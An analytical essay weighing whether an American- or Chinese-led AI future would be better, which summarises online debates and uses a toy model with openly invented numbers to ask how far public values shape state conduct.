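People who argue about which country should lead in AI rarely estimate how much influence the public, the leaders and the AI systems would each have. *China Derangement Syndrome* quotes a speaker who makes the argument bluntly, predicting that whoever wins the race, "that nation's values are going to be reflected in AI". The speaker then warns about surveillance by a communist state, which is a claim about a government, not about what its people value.

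### The forum debate

*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* (OscarD, 2025) makes one of the more careful cases for an American lead. OscarD, who isn't American, wrote the post for the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, partly to check whether his preference came only from his friendships and background.

He sets aside some of the usual reasons for disliking the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Persecution of minorities is terrible, but he doesn't expect it to decide how good a future with trillions of people would be. He tentatively thinks that a regime with superintelligent AI might police speech less, because nobody could overthrow it, though he admits that secure dictatorships have rarely relaxed. Superintelligent AI might also let central planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward. So he expects people in a CCP-led future to have fairly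 good lives on average.

His main objection is that such a future would miss out on something much better. He thinks the best futures require moral discoveries that nobody has made yet, and that liberal societies are more likely to make them. As evidence, he says most recent moral progress began in the West, moral philosophy is stronger there, and Western countries seem more likely to extend concern to animals. When a commenter asked for a source for the claim about philosophy, he conceded it was "more vibes-based".

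OscarD points out that Taiwan shares much of the mainland's culture but does far better on liberalism and pluralism, and he concludes that the problem is less "Chinese values" than the system the CCP has imposed. If he is right, a survey of the Chinese public measures the wrong thing. His other main argument, about safety, doesn't depend on the public's values either. Because China is behind, he expects that any lead it gained would be narrow and that both countries would then race recklessly, while the United States might get far enough ahead to slow down.

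Several replies dispute his conclusion:

- Wei Dai objects that the West is also home to the moral views OscarD would like least, such as the belief that some people deserve eternal punishment. (The survey of attitudes to endless punishment, which one of its researchers raised in the replies, suggests the opposite if its small gap is real.) He also doubts that Western government will survive advanced AI, and might slightly prefer a CCP-led future despite his family's history with the party.
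- The commenter titotal thinks the post treats today's CCP as permanent, although the worldview of China's leaders has changed massively several times in a century. OscarD answers that rulers could use superintelligent AI to lock in their values.
- Joseph Chu argues that a party which is still nominally communist might share the benefits of AI more equally than the owners of American companies would.
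- Kevin Xia asks whether the United States would remain a liberal democracy. He also suggests that China might switch to meat substitutes sooner if they became more efficient, because they are less of a political issue there.
- Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks we should assume that power will be concentrated. What matters then is what the leaders value, and especially how they would go about working out what to do.

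Xia's example is useful because it separates values from conduct. A public that cares little about animals could still stop farming them if a cheaper substitute became available, while a more sympathetic public might keep farming them for decades because eating meat had become a matter of party loyalty.

### Arguments from national values elsewhere

In *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Tomás B. (2025) asked readers of LessWrong to justify the assumption in his title. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and USG is the US government.) One commenter appealed to the character of the American public, arguing that Americans give to charity, don't want an empire and created Wikipedia, so it would be better if that impulse passed "from the people directly into the AGI". The only mechanism the commenter gave was the American writing that goes into a model's training data.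 Chinese models learn from much of the same writing.

Another reply is that a free press, courts and voters can restrain an American government project, and that the world would be more likely to hear about a dangerous mistake. A second part of this reply is that few people ever choose between American AGI and Chinese AGI. A more realistic choice is whether China gets AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after. In that case, multiplying the values gap by the importance of the whole future greatly overstates the stakes of any one decision.

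The argument from culture can also favour China. Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025) claims that China's Confucian and Daoist traditions, which value long-term collective flourishing, make it better prepared than most societies to steer superintelligence. The survey evidence gives little support to this claim, since Chinese respondents have no clear lead in concern for future generations and score very low on universalism. A tradition may also contain ideals that few people live by, as the Western tradition does.

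Anthropic's *2028* (2026) avoids this kind of argument. The American AI company wants democracies to stay ahead because of how the CCP governs, and says its concern is with authoritarian systems, not the Chinese people. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that Anthropic offers a false choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. He thinks it's a big leap from China keeping pace to repression spreading around the world, and notes that an American start-up, Perplexity, lets its customers use a Chinese model. He also isn't convinced that a large American lead would make AI safer, which Anthropic and OscarD expect.

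*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse if it did?* (2026) compares what the two governments have done. China has publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI, which also slow the industry's revenue. In the United States, polls show widespread scepticism about AI, but none of the bills that might have improved safety had passed. The author, a citizen of a US ally, initially felt strongly that China mustn't win but ended up "much more ambivalent".

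### A simple model

The following model combines the different routes from public values to state conduct. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

state conduct = *a* × population values + *b* × elite values + other causes

elite values = *r* × population values + other influences on elites

Here *a* is how far the public moves the state by putting pressure on its leaders, *b* is how far the leaders' own values move it, and *r* is how closely leaders' values follow the public's. Substituting the second line into the first gives the total effect of population values:

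*a* + *b* × *r*

Suppose that *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.5. If the American public scores one unit higher than the Chinese public on some value, pressure alone raises American conduct by 0.3 units relative to Chinese conduct. Because *r* is 0.5, American leaders also score half a unit higher than Chinese leaders, which adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 units. The total difference in conduct is 0.5 units, half the difference between the publics.

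| Situation | *a* | *b* | *r* | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments still need their people | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| AI weakens the public and strengthens leaders | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Power also passes to an unrepresentative few | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| Competition between states leaves leaders little choice | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

In the second row, public pressure has almost disappeared, but the total falls only from 0.50 to 0.40 because leaders have gained influence and still half resemble their publics. If *r* were above about 0.64, public values would predict conduct better than before. In the third row, leaders have very little in common with their publics, and less than a fifth of the gap remains.

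The total in the second row also depends on different evidence. Pressure accounts for 0.30 of the 0.50 in the first row but only 0.05 of the 0.40 in the second. The rest comes through *r*, and nobody has measured the top leaders' values in either country.

Other causes, such as a war scare or a badly designed ministry, could easily outweigh all of this. Suppose they add a random amount to the difference between the two states' conduct, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. If the American public leads by one unit, the American state behaves better than the Chinese state 69 percent of the time in the first row, 66 percent in the second and 58 percent in the third. If the American public leads by 0.2 units, the figures are 54, 53 and 52 percent.

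### Allowing for measurement error

These figures assume that the survey measured the gap between the publics correctly. Some of any observed gap is probably error, and a very large gap is especially suspect, because a country can rank last partly by chance.

1. National averages for universalism have a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, which follows from the spread of answers within countries and the between-country share. Squaring this gives a variance of about 18.
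2. Suppose that errors from translation, sampling and interviewing have a standard deviation of 3 points per country (an invented figure). Their variance is 9, so half of the variation between national averages is error.
3. The best estimate of a true gap is then half of the observed one. The 14 points between China and the United States become 7.
4. Multiplying by the total effects in the first three rows gives a predicted gap in conduct of 3.5, 2.8 or 1.3 points.

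The correction works only for errors that are equally likely to raise or lower a country's score. If the closed borders of 2020 made Chinese respondents in particular less generous to foreigners, we would have to estimate that effect and subtract it separately.

### How much each value should count

As long as the total effect is positive, it changes the size of the predicted gap but not its direction. The direction depends mostly on which values one counts and how much weight each gets. The next table gives rough estimates of the American lead over China on four values, in standard deviations among individuals.

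| Value | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for future generations | −0.1 | A guess, since the adjusted gap was small and not significant |
| Universalism | +0.5 | Half of the estimated gap, to allow for error |
| Preferring freedom to security | +0.8 | After subtracting 35 points from the Chinese preference for security |
| Openness to banning a technology that harms future people | −0.2 | The adjusted gap in how many people reject every argument for a ban |

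A reader can now choose weights for the rows above and add them up to get a combined lead. The table below lists the weights in the same order as those rows, and its last two columns show the combined lead multiplied by the total effects of 0.40 and 0.19.

| What the reader cares about | Weights (%) | Combined American lead | Conduct (0.40) | Conduct (0.19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally | 25, 25, 25, 25 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
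| Mostly freedom and universalism | 20, 30, 40, 10 | +0.43 | +0.17 | +0.08 |
| Mostly the future and limits on technology | 45, 5, 5, 45 | −0.07 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| All four equally, but security is better than freedom | 25, 25, 25, 25 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.03 |

If the weight is split evenly within each pair, China comes out ahead only when concern for the future and openness to a ban together get more than about 81 percent of it. Most of the American lead comes from the question about freedom and security, so it is less robust than that figure suggests. Someone who thinks the Chinese answer to that question is wiser gets the opposite result from the same data. A commenter on *How confident are you that it's preferable for America to develop AGI before China does?* calls China's lack of respect for personal freedoms one of the best arguments for preferring an American victory, partly because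 they think this disregard makes a permanent worldwide dictatorship more likely. This is a reason to give freedom a lot of weight, but the commenter's evidence is mostly what the Chinese government has done.

All the predicted gaps in conduct are small. Even the largest, +0.17, would mean that the American state behaves better than the Chinese state only about 57 percent of the time, if other causes are as large as assumed earlier.

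The sign can also change because of how leaders are selected. Suppose American politics selects more strongly than Chinese politics against people who care about strangers. If the American public leads by one unit, this difference in selection would have to lower American leaders by 1.25 units relative to Chinese leaders to cancel the American advantage in conduct in the first row of the model. In the second row, 0.57 units would be enough, and in the third, 0.27. Strong selection for ambition could produce a shift of a whole unit, which wouldn't reverse the result today but would in both rows where AI has strengthened the leaders.

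### Common mistakes

The most common mistake is reading an average as a description of individuals. In the argument about Wikipedia, the typical American stands in for whoever would control a future American AI, but that might be a president and two chief executives. People also make the reverse mistake of reading a minority's views as a description of the whole country. OscarD counts longtermism and utilitarianism in the West's favour because they are more prominent there, while admitting that they are still very niche. Wei Dai's reply about eternal punishment also draws on a minority. Both arguments need separate evidence that the minority influences those in power.

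It's also easy to count one cultural difference several times. Universalism, the radius of trust and loyalty to one's group are different measures, but they probably all reflect how much people favour those close to them. Suppose the reader who prefers security to freedom adds two more measures of this kind, each with an American lead of 0.5, and weights all six equally. The combined result moves from −0.15 to +0.07, which puts the United States ahead without any new information about either country. The reader can avoid this by first deciding how much partiality should count, then dividing that weight among the measures of it.

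Finally, people choose measures that favour their own side, often without noticing. OscarD mentioned, but gave little weight to, a ranking in which China came last of 24 countries for charitable giving, at 0.03 percent of GDP compared with 1.44 percent in the United States. Chu replied that many Chinese people consider such help the job of families or the government. Chu in turn cited a 2023 Ipsos survey that ranked China the happiest country, whereas the World Happiness Report placed it 68th of 147. Another commenter pointed out that Ipsos recruits online and so misses much of the poorer half of the population, and Chu changed his mind.

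Some people also have money at stake. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the threat of China to argue for looser regulation and military partnerships, though it accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the threat. If two countries don't really differ overall, an advocate for either could expect about five of ten measures to favour it. Writing down the measures and their weights before looking up either country's scores makes it harder to select only the favourable ones.
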